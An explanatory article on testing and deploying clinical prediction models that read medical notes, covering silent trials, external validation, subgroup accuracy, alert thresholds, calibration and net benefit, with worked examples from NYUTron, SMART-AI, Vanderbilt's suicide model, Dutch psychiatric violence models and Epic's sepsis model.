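NYU has since used the predictions in practice. In June 2023 NVIDIA, the chip company that collaborated on the project, reported that the model had scored more than 50,000 discharges and that physicians were receiving the predictions by email. NYU Langone Health's undated page *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* also describes NYUTron as in use. The team was planning a clinical trial to test whether acting on the predictions reduces readmissions, but appears not to have published any results. It is unclear whether the hospitals still use NYUTron, now that Jiang and colleagues have built a larger successor.

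### SMART-AI and the problem of few cases

Wisconsin's silent test of SMART-AI was far smaller, with 100 adult hospital stays from 2021. Afshar and colleagues had a physician review the stays and compared the physician's judgement with the model's output. Sensitivity was 93% and specificity 92%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the result, ran from 66% to 99%.

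The interval is so wide because sensitivity depends only on the patients who have the condition. The published figures fit a sample in which 14 patients misused opioids and the model found 13. A model with a true sensitivity of only 66% would find at least 13 out of 14 about one time in 40, so the test cannot confidently rule out a sensitivity that low. If the model had found 130 out of 140, the sensitivity would be the same, but the interval would shrink to roughly 87 to 97%. The Wisconsin team expected about 3% of inpatients to misuse opioids, so a sample with 140 cases would need around 4,700 unselected patients.

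A random sample of 100 would have contained only about three cases. The team therefore included extra patients with diagnostic codes for substance use. This was a sensible way to save reviewing time, but coded cases tend to be the obvious ones, so the measured sensitivity is probably too high.

Afshar and colleagues describe the results as similar to earlier validation studies. That is reasonable for sensitivity, but the specificity at Rush was 99%. If 30 of every 1,000 inpatients misuse opioids, a specificity of 92% would produce about 78 false alerts, compared with about 10 at 99%. The developers had planned for 26 alerts in total. The true number of false alerts is probably well below 78, because the sample had extra patients with other substance problems, who are easier to mistake for opioid cases. A larger sample of ordinary inpatients would have given a much better estimate.

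It is also doubtful whether the accuracy figures came from a silent trial in the usual sense. The stays dated from 2021, and the team describes this stage as a check of predictive performance "in a retrospective setting". The team did test the connection to the record system live, and it delivered a result within minutes of a clinician entering a note. Readers therefore cannot tell from the 93% whether late or missing notes would lower the model's sensitivity in daily use.

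*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues of silent trials, in which a model runs on live data without affecting care. The review found large differences in how researchers name and report these trials, and no formal guidance on running them. Adelaide University's statement about the same review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), adds that some trials used measures with little clinical value and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is now developing guidance, and its lead, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory. Until a standard exists, a hospital that hears a tool has "passed silent testing" should ask how many events the test included and whether the model read the notes as they arrived.

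### Vanderbilt's suicide-risk model

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran a much more thorough silent trial, although its model reads no notes. It predicts suicide attempts from coded data, including diagnoses, medications, previous visits, age, sex, race and a measure of deprivation in the patient's postal area. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that the model misses important predictors that staff record only in free text.

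From June 2019 to April 2020, the software calculated a risk whenever an adult registered for an inpatient stay, emergency visit or outpatient operation. It produced 115,905 predictions for 77,973 patients and triggered no alerts. The researchers used diagnostic codes to find suicide attempts within 30 days of discharge, then read the charts to confirm that the patient had intended to die. They counted 129 attempts by 85 people. They could not count attempts treated only at other hospitals or deaths by suicide.

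The model's AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.90 in development. In development, it had to distinguish 3,250 people who had attempted suicide from 12,695 who had no history of an attempt. That is easier than identifying who will next attempt suicide among everyone who comes to a hospital. Many of those patients have similar risk factors, and only about one prediction in 900 preceded an attempt.

The change in frequency also worsened the model's calibration, as the researchers had expected. They used outcomes from the first five months to fit a simple correction, and a statistical test showed no clear miscalibration in the next five. A silent trial is a good time to make such a correction because nobody is yet acting on the wrong probabilities.

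The model's accuracy varied between parts of the hospital. The AUC was 0.84 in the adult hospital, 0.70 in the emergency department and 0.54 in behavioural health, where the model was barely better than guessing. Walsh and colleagues suggest that risk factors are too common among psychiatric patients to distinguish well between them, and that psychiatric staff are already treating suicidal patients, which changes the outcome even without an alert. There were also few suicide attempts in that group. A hospital that looked only at the overall AUC might have switched the model on in behavioural health.

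In the group with the highest predicted risk, there was one later suicide attempt for every 271 patients and one case of suicidal thoughts for every 23. Walsh and colleagues consider 271 feasible and compare it with the figure for cholesterol screening, which was 418 when researchers introduced this measure. The comparison is too favorable to the suicide model because the cholesterol figure is the number of people screened to prevent one cardiac death, while the Vanderbilt figure is the number flagged to find one attempt. Preventing one attempt would require flagging more than 271 patients, since no intervention works every time.

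### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial cannot show whether an alert changes care, because no clinician receives one. An accurate score may add nothing to what the doctor already knows, or it may lead to a consultation that the patient refuses. The 27 readmissions at NYU were called preventable only because a physician thought afterwards that better care could have helped. To prevent one, the doctor signing the note would have had to believe the prediction and work out what was wrong. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* similarly notes that the word "prospective" is no evidence of benefit if a system only ran alongside care.

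The run can still set an upper limit on the alert's benefit. As in a retrospective test, researchers can exclude flagged patients for whom staff had already acted. If 60 of 100 patients flagged for opioid misuse already had an addiction consultation ordered, an alert could prompt a first consultation for at most 40. If nearly all 100 already had one, the hospital might reasonably decide not to introduce the alert.

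Some clinicians have to see a model's output before its effect can be measured. Vanderbilt later tested alerts from its suicide model in a trial. NYU researchers have built another tool that uses language models to summarise the admitting doctor's note and predict whether the patient will need a nursing facility. According to NYU Langone Health's *AI Tool Accurately Predicts Need Posthospital Nursing Care*, the tool is now an option in the record system for internal medicine patients. William Small, one of its developers, hopes for a randomised trial that displays the prediction in some cases and hides it in others. The hidden cases would amount to a silent trial, and comparing the two groups would show what displaying the prediction changed.

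## Will it work in another hospital, for other patients, or next year?

A silent trial measures accuracy in one hospital over a few months. Another hospital that wants to use the model needs to validate it externally, on its own patients. NYUTron's live run was not an external validation, because the model was trained on notes from the same health system. The supply of notes can be narrow, as it is in psychiatry. *Natural Language Processing Applied to Psychiatric Clinical Notes* (Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and found only one public database among their sources. A single mental health trust in south London supplied notes for 24 of the studies.

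### Violence on Dutch psychiatric wards

In *Machine Learning Approach to Inpatient Violence Risk Assessment*, Menger, Spruit and colleagues (2019) applied each of two hospitals' trained text models to the other hospital's patients. The models predicted which psychiatric inpatients would threaten or attack another person. The data covered 3,189 admissions to the university hospital in Utrecht and 3,253 to a general psychiatric hospital in the Rotterdam area. Each model used notes psychiatrists and nurses wrote from four weeks before admission until 24 hours after it. An admission counted as violent if staff reported at least one verbal or physical incident between 24 hours and four weeks after admission.

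Paragraph2vec, a method that accounts for word order and context, converted each patient's notes into a list of numbers. A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, then learned to separate violent from non-violent admissions. The team developed this method in Utrecht, used it to train a second model on Rotterdam's notes, and then applied each model to the other site's notes.

| Tested in | Trained in | AUC | Violent admissions flagged | Positive predictive value |
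|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | Utrecht | 0.797 | 97 of 290 (33%) | 34% |
| Utrecht | Rotterdam | 0.722 | 72 of 290 (25%) | 25% |
| Rotterdam | Rotterdam | 0.764 | 83 of 247 (34%) | 34% |
| Rotterdam | Utrecht | 0.643 | 33 of 247 (13%) | 13% |

Menger and colleagues describe the 0.764 as an external validation of their method. It shows that the same method works when a model is trained in a second hospital, but only swapping the hospitals' models shows how a finished model performs elsewhere. In Rotterdam, the Utrecht model found fewer than half as many violent admissions as the local one.

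A model could perform worse when a hospital actually adopts it than it did in these tests. In all four tests, the number of flagged admissions is almost the same as the number that involved violence, which suggests that the researchers adjusted the threshold to each test site. A hospital that installed a model with a fixed threshold might get far more flags than it could handle, or hardly any.

Menger and colleagues cite a review in which four common violence questionnaires had a median AUC of 0.72, and a study in which trained psychiatrists reached 0.70. The models scored somewhat higher than that in the hospitals where they were developed, but the Utrecht model scored lower in Rotterdam. These comparisons are rough because the patients differed.

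*Machine learning for violence risk assessment using Dutch clinical notes* (Mosteiro, Rijcken and colleagues, 2022) compared BERTje, a transformer pretrained on general Dutch text, with simpler methods on 4,280 admission periods from Utrecht, 425 of which involved violence. After fine-tuning, BERTje had AUCs of about 0.66, while the simpler methods reached 0.78 to 0.79.

BERTje can process only 512 tokens at a time, while the median Utrecht patient in the earlier study had about 2,100 words of notes, so the team had to cut or summarise the text. BERTje's vocabulary also lacked some of the ward's shorthand, such as "cq" and "#". In addition, 425 violent cases are few for a network of that size. The study is therefore weak evidence against transformers in general, though it is good evidence against using BERTje in this way. Newer transformers accept much longer texts, and a hospital can pretrain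 one on its own notes, as NYU did.

Neither group's model appears to have been used on a ward. Menger, Spruit and Scheepers (2021), in *Kennisontwikkeling in de klinische psychiatrie*, still described clinical use as a possibility. Mosteiro and colleagues reported that Utrecht was using the Brøset Violence Checklist, which is scored from 0 to 6. UMC Utrecht's public list, *AI Applications in use*, includes a model for missed appointments and two tools that draft text, but no violence model. A 2025 presentation by the hospital's data scientists, *Huidige AI-implementaties binnen de zorg*, doesn't include one either. Such lists can be incomplete, and the Rotterdam hospital might have used a model on its wards without announcing it.

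### Why text travels badly

Menger and colleagues listed the 20 terms most consistently linked to violence, or to its absence, at each hospital. The two lists share only forms of "aggressive" and "walk". Utrecht's list includes "colleague" and "door", while Rotterdam's includes "staff", "office" and "cvd", an abbreviation the paper doesn't translate. A model trained in Utrecht has had little chance to learn what "cvd" or "office" signals on a Rotterdam ward.

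The patients also differed. In Utrecht their average age was 34 and 48% were men, while in Rotterdam their average age was 46 and 65% were men. Substance-related disorders were almost four times as common in Rotterdam. It is therefore unclear from the swap how much of the models' lost accuracy was due to differences in wording and how much to differences in patients.

Differences in note templates between hospitals can cause more errors than differences in vocabulary. If a hospital's admission form prints "Heroin use: denies" by default, that line could put a heroin code into the input for nearly every patient, because SMART-AI runs with its negation module off. Converting words to standard medical concepts removes some local variation, but it does not help when a phrase is informative at only one of two hospitals.

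Hospitals also divide the writing differently. In one hospital, a nurse may record a conversation with the family, while in another a social worker records it in a part of the record that the model never receives. The length of the notes can matter too. In the random forests that Mosteiro and colleagues examined, one of their simpler methods, the patient's age and the number of words in the notes most often ranked among the most important features. Violent admissions had longer notes on average. But length also depends on staffing and habit, so a model trained on a ward where people write briefly could overestimate the risk of violence on a ward where everyone writes at length.

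The meaning of the outcome can also change. Mosteiro and colleagues found words such as "hit" or "kick" in later notes for 43% of the admissions labelled non-violent. Most of the passages they checked were about kicked furniture, past events or hypothetical ones, but some clearly described violence that nobody had reported. They also found that practitioners had different standards for what counts as an incident. If one hospital reports every threat and another reports only injuries, a 10% risk means something different at each.

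A model that learned Dutch words won't work on English notes. A general language model that reads both languages avoids this problem, but it still depends on what staff choose to write down. It is unclear whether Dutch notes are harder to learn from. Mosteiro and colleagues describe their results as worse than the AUCs of 0.85 and higher reported for English notes, but the studies they cite appear to concern other outcomes, including delirium and high-cost care.

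Combining notes with coded facts may help a model work in other hospitals. *Development of a machine learning model for predicting compulsory psychiatric care* (2025) describes a model from one Dutch institution that identified just over half of compulsory-care cases 60 days ahead, and about nine in ten of its flags were correct. The best predictor was a previous episode of compulsory care, which should mean much the same in any Dutch hospital. Notes improved the predictions, mainly over shorter periods. Whether the model would be as accurate elsewhere is still unknown.

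### Should a hospital retrain the model?

A hospital that gets a model from elsewhere can use it as is, adjust only its threshold and calibration, or retrain it on local notes. These adjustments do not normally change how the model ranks patients, so they cannot correct how it interprets an abbreviation such as "cvd".

Retraining a model on a new hospital's own data can help it work there. In two Dutch hospitals, Menger and colleagues found that the locally trained model had a higher AUC than the imported one, by 0.075 in Utrecht and 0.121 in Rotterdam. They reasonably take this as support for local training, although two hospitals are a small sample.

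A hospital that retrains the model on its own data may struggle to collect enough violent incidents. Each Dutch model learned from more than 3,000 admissions, fewer than 300 of which involved violence, and a small hospital might need many years to collect that many. Retraining produces a new model, so the accuracy published for the old one no longer applies, and the hospital has to repeat the temporal test and the silent trial. If staff fail to report some incidents, the new model will also learn from records that wrongly show no violence.

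Both Dutch teams suggest federated learning to get around the shortage. Each hospital trains a shared model on its own notes and passes on the changes to the model's parameters, so the notes never leave the hospital. The model would learn from more cases and writing styles, but each hospital would still have to test it on its own patients.

Local retraining is probably worth the work for a hospital with a few hundred recorded events. A hospital with only a few dozen should test the model as delivered, adjust the threshold, and be prepared to reject it.

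### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals can adopt a model widely before anyone outside the company that built it has tested it properly. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an outside test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet.

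Part of the gap came from a disagreement about what counts as sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objects that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. But later tests gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's tools generally had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own figures. The sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65, according to the technology news site TechTarget. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

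The sepsis model uses coded data, so its failure is only indirect evidence about models that read notes. But the word "office" can mean different things in different hospitals, while a temperature of 39°C means the same in all of them. If a model built on measurements can lose this much accuracy, a text-based model needs external testing at least as much.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital trains or tunes on its own records. Its inputs include diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, medication and nurses' structured assessments, but not free-text notes (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong and colleagues ran both versions at their four health systems. The second was better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. But Epic had also changed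 the type of model and addressed earlier criticisms of its methods, so we cannot attribute all of the improvement to local tuning.

Local tuning also did not make scores comparable across hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had used Emory's threshold.

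Adoption again outpaced outside testing. Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version by August 2025, but when Wong and colleagues published their external test across several centres in February 2026, they knew of no earlier one. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

A vendor's AUC depends partly on how sepsis is defined and which patients are included. Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently on 198,494 visits at nine hospitals in Massachusetts General's parent system. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With the middle definition, it was 0.89 for all visits but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Very few of them had sepsis, and ranking such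 patients low raises a model's AUC considerably. A hospital should therefore ask for the AUC among the kind of patients who would trigger its alerts.

### Other patients in the same hospital

A model can perform well on average and still work badly for some groups of patients. With text, one possible cause is that their notes contain less information. The note on the man with the infected arm is informative because his sister came with him and somebody wrote down what she said. If he had come alone, or had spoken little English, it might have read "L forearm cellulitis, poor historian". People who rarely see a doctor also have fewer earlier notes. With less text, a model has fewer signs of risk to detect, and may well give a low score to a patient the staff know little about.

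Other notes contain stigmatising language, which is wording that blames or discredits the patient. Suppose two patients ask for more oxycodone. One note reads "reports severe pain, requests further dose", and the other reads "claims severe pain, drug-seeking". A model trained to detect opioid misuse could easily learn to score the second note higher. If staff use such words more often about one ethnic group, its members will get higher scores for the same behaviour. Leaving ethnicity out of the inputs does not solve this, because the wording still differs.

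The outcome labels can reflect the same prejudice. If nurses report shouting by a young man but overlook it in an elderly woman, a model trained on those reports to predict violence will overestimate the danger from young men. Testing it against the same reports will then count its biased predictions as correct.

#### How a subgroup check works

The researchers freeze the model and its threshold and decide in advance which groups to compare. For each group, they count the patients and the events, then calculate the AUC, sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration, with confidence intervals. Sensitivity at the chosen threshold is the most important measure of missed patients, because two groups can have the same AUC while the tool catches 80% of cases in one and 50% in the other.

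The check is possible only if the data identify the groups. Menger and colleagues had each patient's sex, year of birth and diagnosis, but not ethnicity, so they could not have compared accuracy between ethnic groups. Dutta and colleagues had much more to work with. These are some of their results for the sepsis model, using the same definition as for the 0.89 above:

| Group | Visits with sepsis | AUC (95% confidence interval) |
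|---|---|---|
| White | 4,520 of 138,082 | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) |
| Black or African American | 495 of 23,709 | 0.92 (0.90–0.93) |
| Asian | 209 of 6,940 | 0.91 (0.89–0.92) |
| Multiracial or other | 36 of 2,268 | 0.90 (0.85–0.94) |
| Admitted from obstetrics | 1 of 1,397 | 0.80 (0.78–0.81) |

The AUC was slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients. This is mildly reassuring, but an alert could still catch a larger share of cases in one group than in the other. The result is also weak evidence about text-based models, because this model reads no notes.

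The AUC in the obstetric row is not evidence of how well the model performs, because only one patient in that group had sepsis. It is simply the share of the other obstetric patients whom the model ranked below her. Under another definition of sepsis, which also produced a single obstetric case, the AUC was 0.04. Both confidence intervals are misleadingly narrow because the researchers calculated them by repeatedly drawing new samples from the same patients. No such sample can contain a different woman with sepsis, so the intervals leave out the main source of uncertainty, which is how the model would rank other women with sepsis.

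Sensitivity estimates are uncertain in the same way when numbers are small. Suppose a violence model catches 80 of 240 violent patients in a large group and 4 of 12 in a small one. Sensitivity is 33% in both, but the 95% interval is about 28 to 40% for the large group and about 14 to 61% for the small one. Even if the model were twice as good or half as good for the small group, a team would probably not detect the difference with this test, so finding no difference is not evidence that the model is fair. However, a team that compares 20 groups will probably find a difference or two by chance.

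Pooling several years or several hospitals gives more cases but mixes different ways of writing notes. Researchers can also review extra charts from small patient groups, which at least gives them better outcome labels. If the confidence interval is still wide, nobody knows how well the model works for those patients.

### Next year's notes

Neither Dutch study tested whether a model would still work in later years. Both used cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into five parts and test a model on each part after training it on the other four. The training data therefore included notes from the same years as the test data. One of the most predictive terms in the Utrecht study was "ibs", the abbreviation for an emergency detention order. In January 2020 a new Dutch law replaced that order in general psychiatry with one under a different name, so a model trained on older notes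 would have lost a useful predictor almost immediately.

Software that drafts notes could change far more of the text. UMC Utrecht uses a large language model to draft the account of a patient's stay in discharge letters from its adult and neonatal intensive care units. Another tool summarises patients' histories before appointments at the anaesthesiology clinic. Clinicians review and complete every draft. The hospital has good reason to use these tools more widely. According to its 2025 presentation, a discharge letter takes about an hour to write, and the hospital has about 28,000 admissions a year.

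These tools would barely affect the violence models, which read psychiatrists' and nurses' notes from around the time of admission. They could affect a model like NYUTron much more, because it reads discharge notes. The points that follow are inferred from how the models work, not measured.

A drafted note may spell out abbreviations, which could help a model pretrained on ordinary prose and hurt one that had learned the local shorthand. It may also be longer, in which case Mosteiro and colleagues' random forests might rate calm patients as more dangerous, and NYUTron, which cuts off long notes, might miss the useful part. The draft could also drop the question mark from "?early withdrawal", or leave out the sister's remark about the empty bottle. But a tool that works from a recording of the conversation might keep a remark that a hurried doctor would have left out.

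A drafting tool can change a patient's risk score even when a doctor approves the draft, because two equally accurate notes can get different scores. A hospital can test for this before it introduces the tool. For a few hundred patients, staff write the note as usual while the tool drafts another, which a clinician corrects. The team then runs the frozen risk model on both versions and compares the scores and the number of patients flagged. Once the outcomes are known, the team can also compare sensitivity if there are enough events.

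If only the scores shift, recalibration may be enough. If the ranking gets worse, the model needs retraining on drafted notes, which take time to accumulate. The 290 violent admissions used to train Utrecht's first violence model took more than five and a half years to collect.

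## What must clinicians decide before an alert goes live?

Clinicians should choose the action an alert will prompt before they choose its threshold, because the action determines how much harm a false alarm can do. A false alarm that leads to a search or a locked door can do much more harm than one that leads only to two minutes of questions.

### Which action, and who takes it?

SMART-AI's alert recommends a consultation with the addiction service that Wisconsin's hospital has run since 1991. Before the alert, the hospital formally screened patients for alcohol misuse but asked only one question about other drugs, and doctors called the addiction team when they saw fit. Afshar and colleagues describe a team of four physicians and three counsellors who can assess a patient's opioid use, offer brief counselling, start or adjust medication, provide harm-reduction services, and refer the patient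 to treatment outside the hospital. A hospital without such a team would have to choose another action or do without the alert. According to the review *Artificial intelligence for alcohol, opioid, and cannabis use disorders screening and management*, only well-resourced institutions have so far met all the conditions for using such tools successfully.

A less burdensome response to an alert is a short screening test. *Risk Alert System to Facilitate Universal Suicide Risk Screening in Emergency Care* (López-Fernández, Rodríguez Valderas and colleagues, 2026) describes CARES, a project to build a suicide-risk alert for emergency departments in Catalonia. The model uses coded data, not notes, and is still a prototype. Its alert would prompt a clinician to give the patient a brief validated questionnaire, and only patients who screened positive would get a fuller assessment. The clinician and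 the patient would still decide on treatment.

The hospital must also decide who receives the alert. At Wisconsin, it appears to any inpatient clinician who opens the patient's chart. This makes it more likely that somebody sees it in time, but a visiting specialist may reasonably leave it to the patient's main team, who may never hear about it. When the CARES researchers met with clinicians, people with lived experience of suicide risk and other advisers, the group warned that an alert without a clear response protocol would burden staff and lose credibility.

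### What counts as a true case?

Clinicians who disagree about what the model should detect will also disagree about which alerts are false. SMART-AI's developers define risk of opioid use disorder as using opioids for non-prescribed or illicit reasons. The man with the infected arm takes "a couple extra" of his own tablets when his back hurts. An addiction physician might well want to see him, while a ward doctor might decide that his pain is poorly treated and call the alert a mistake. It helps to settle such cases in advance, using real charts.

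It is harder to decide how to respond to an alert that covers several kinds of event. *Advancing Psychiatric Safety With the Predictive Risk Identification for Mental Health Events* (Dolatabadi, Tamayo Velasquez and colleagues, 2026) describes PRIME, a model that uses coded data from a psychiatric hospital in Ontario to predict whether a patient will have any recorded adverse event in the next 24 hours, including self-harm, a suicide attempt or violence towards someone else. Pooling these events gives the model more cases to learn from. But a nurse can't tell from a single flag whether to prepare for self-harm, by removing dangerous objects and staying with the patient, or for an assault, which may require moving other patients away.

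The CARES advisers wanted separate predictions for suicide and non-fatal self-harm. They were also interested in a horizon of about a week, because emergency staff have to decide what to do now. The researchers plan to predict events over one, six and twelve months. A shorter horizon fits the decision better, but fewer events occur within it, so there are more false alarms for every correct alert.

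### Why do rare conditions produce so many false alarms?

When a condition is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than there are true cases. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 inpatients if 2.3% misuse opioids and the model catches 87% of those who do.

| Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.4% | 20 | 6 | 77% |
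| 99% | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| 92% | 20 | 78 | 20% |

The top row is close to SMART-AI's published results at Rush, which were a specificity of 99% and a positive predictive value of 76%. These two figures are consistent only if the specificity was slightly above 99% before rounding. A difference lost in rounding therefore changes the positive predictive value by ten percentage points.

The bottom row uses the specificity from Wisconsin's small silent test. At that specificity, the addiction team would see almost five flagged patients for each one who misused opioids, compared with 1.3 in the top row. The true specificity was probably higher, for the reasons given in the section on silent trials.

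A confirmatory screen can catch many of these errors. Suppose a nurse asks each flagged patient a few questions, which correctly clear 90% of the false flags and wrongly clear 10% of the correct ones. In the bottom row, the addiction team would receive 18 correct referrals and about 8 false ones, instead of 20 and 78. The nurse would need time to question 98 patients per 1,000.

### How did Wisconsin choose its threshold?

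Afshar and colleagues compared several thresholds on patients from outside Wisconsin. One was the point where sensitivity and specificity are closest to equal. For a rare condition, that threshold tends to produce many false alarms because patients without the condition far outnumber those with it. The researchers chose 0.05, where specificity was much higher than sensitivity and the model flagged 26 patients per 1,000. Wisconsin's addiction clinicians accepted this as a manageable number of consultation requests.

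The hospital had about 500 adult stays a week in the months after launch, so flagging 26 per 1,000 would mean 13 flagged patients a week. Before the alert, the addiction team had been seeing opioid patients in about 14 of every 1,000 stays. If every flag had led to an extra consultation, the team's opioid caseload would have nearly tripled. The real increase would have been smaller, since doctors would have referred many of the flagged patients anyway.

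The forecast was far too high. In the first eight months, the alert fired in 157 stays, or about 9 per 1,000. Opioid misuse may have been less common among Wisconsin's patients, or the model may have scored them lower and missed more cases. The hospital had also excluded some patients from the alert. The silent test could not have revealed the difference because its 100 stays were specially selected. Running the model silently on every admission for a few weeks would have shown the alert rate in advance, without chart review.

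The forecast was also for the number of patients, not the number of pop-ups. The alert reappears when clinicians open the chart until somebody acts on it, so it can interrupt ward staff far more often than it creates work for the addiction team.

NYUTron's threshold was set to catch at least 80% of readmissions, with no limit on the workload. In its live run, the model flagged 45% of discharges (about 13,080 of 29,286), or roughly 109 patients a day, of whom about 22 would return within 30 days. If each flag led to a 15-minute phone call, the calls would take about 27 hours of staff time a day. One nurse could phone about 32 patients in an eight-hour shift, so a hospital with only one nurse for this job would need a much higher threshold.

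López-Fernández and colleagues plan to help their advisers make this choice by reporting how many false alarms CARES produces when it catches 70% of cases, how many cases it catches at 95% specificity, and what share of emergency visits would trigger an alert. Even at 95% specificity, the alert would fire for one in twenty patients who do not go on to harm themselves.

### How much is a correct flag worth?

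Capacity determines how many patients a hospital can deal with, but not whether dealing with them is worthwhile. Net benefit is a measure that puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

N is the number of patients, and p is the lowest risk at which clinicians would want to act. Suppose they would phone patients whose risk of readmission is at least 10%. Among patients at exactly 10%, they accept nine unnecessary calls to reach one patient who will be readmitted, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a correct flag.

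In the live run reported by Jiang and colleagues, 2,692 of NYUTron's flags were correct and about 10,388 were false. With p at 10%, the first term is 0.092 and the second is 0.039, so the net benefit is 0.053, equivalent to 53 correct flags per 1,000 discharges with no false alarms. Phoning everyone would have a net benefit of 0.013, and phoning nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

The result depends heavily on p:

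| Lowest risk worth a call | False alarms accepted per correct flag | Net benefit of NYUTron's flags | Net benefit of flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13 | 0.065 | 0.045 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.053 | 0.013 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.003 | −0.110 |
| 25% | 3 | −0.026 | −0.184 |

Every row uses the flags NYUTron produced at its threshold of 0.07. Clinicians who wanted to act only at a risk of 25% should raise the threshold to match. If they left it at 0.07, they would do worse by their own standard than with no model.

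These figures overstate NYUTron's benefit because they give full credit for flagging planned and unpreventable readmissions. Net benefit also does not account for capacity, so it cannot replace the staffing calculation.

The right value of p can differ between departments that use the same model. The CARES advisers wanted high sensitivity in general emergency departments, where staff might otherwise never ask about suicide. In psychiatric emergency services, they preferred higher specificity, to avoid tiring staff with alerts. This makes sense because psychiatric staff are likely to ask most patients about suicide anyway.

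### Why do thresholds need calibrated probabilities?

The reasoning behind p holds only if a patient with a score of 10% has a 10% risk. If a model's scores are twice the true risks, a patient at the 10% threshold has a 5% risk, and the nurse makes 19 unnecessary calls for each useful one at that score instead of nine. A threshold based purely on capacity, such as the highest 26 scores in every 1,000, works if the model ranks patients well. But the hospital can't tell whether the patients just above it are worth seeing unless the probabilities are about right.

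Two 2026 papers show how easily language models fail on this point. *CURA* presents a training method meant to improve calibration. Its developers fine-tune a clinical language model on discharge summaries in the usual way, then train 32 small classifiers on the model's internal representation of each note and average their predictions. The training penalises confident mistakes and pulls each patient's predicted risk towards the event rate among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes.

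The method improved the Brier score (the average squared error) on all five tasks compared with ordinary training. However, any set of probabilities should also beat the score from giving every patient the same risk, equal to the overall event rate. That score is the event rate multiplied by one minus the event rate. The last column below gives it, calculated from the event rates in the paper.

| Outcome | Ordinary training | CURA | Same risk for everyone |
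|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 7 days of discharge | 0.032 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| Death within 30 days of discharge | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Death in hospital | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.017 |
| More than a day in intensive care | 0.105 | 0.085 | 0.024 |
| Discharge within 12 hours | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.007 |

Lower values are better, so CURA's probabilities did worse than a constant prediction on every task. This is probably because the training gives extra weight to the rare patients who had the event, which pushes predicted risks up. The model still ranks patients well for some outcomes, with an AUC of 0.892 for death within 7 days. Recalibrating it on local outcomes would probably fix much of the problem, but the current scores are unsuitable for setting an alert threshold.

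The paper also reports that CURA had the lowest rate of "false reassurance" on four of the five tasks. Patients are falsely reassured if they have the event despite a low predicted risk and high certainty. But certainty is calculated from the predicted risk, so the reassured patients are those with a predicted risk below about 1.3%. A model could eliminate false reassurance by raising every patient's score above that threshold, so this result is weak evidence that CURA is safer.

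The other paper, *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, tested a popular way of improving prompts. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, the discharge summaries of cancer patients and asked whether each would die within 90 days. They then added the notes and outcomes of five similar patients to the prompt.

With the summary alone, the model predicted death for 36% of patients, but only 16% died. Adding five similar patients to the prompt lowered the predicted share to 18% and raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, but the AUC fell from 0.858 to 0.818. Predicting survival for every patient would have been 84% accurate. Five randomly chosen patients had almost the same effect as five similar ones. The model's answers followed the number of deaths among the examples, and it gave less weight to the patient's own note.

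The Brier score also improved, from 0.227 to 0.144, but giving every patient the average risk for their type of cancer would have scored better, at about 0.13. The researchers conclude that a hospital would have to calibrate such scores on its own data before using them.

Their results show the risk of choosing a threshold by accuracy. The most accurate thresholds were 0.998 or higher, at which the model predicted death for only 9% of patients. The average of sensitivity and specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.65. An oncology team that used such a threshold to decide whom to approach about supportive care would miss many of the people it wanted to reach.

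The wording of the question also affected the predictions. With another phrasing and no examples, the model predicted death for 69% of patients. A hospital that uses a prompted model should therefore treat the prompt as part of the tool and recheck the threshold whenever the prompt is edited.

### Which patients should the alert leave out?

An alert is pointless for patients who are already receiving the care it recommends. CARES excludes people who come to the emergency department because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, since Catalonia already requires a face-to-face psychiatric evaluation for them. An opioid alert could skip patients the addiction team is already seeing. Clinicians may also want to exclude dying patients who receive opioids for comfort.

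Sensible exclusions can make a model look worse. Suppose SMART-AI flags 26 patients, 20 of them correctly, and doctors have already referred 10 of those 20. If the alert skips these 10, only 10 of the remaining 16 flags are correct, and the positive predictive value drops from 77% to 63%, even though the skipped patients were already getting help. The hospital should calculate its expected accuracy after applying the exclusions, and each exclusion must use only information that is in the record when the alert fires.

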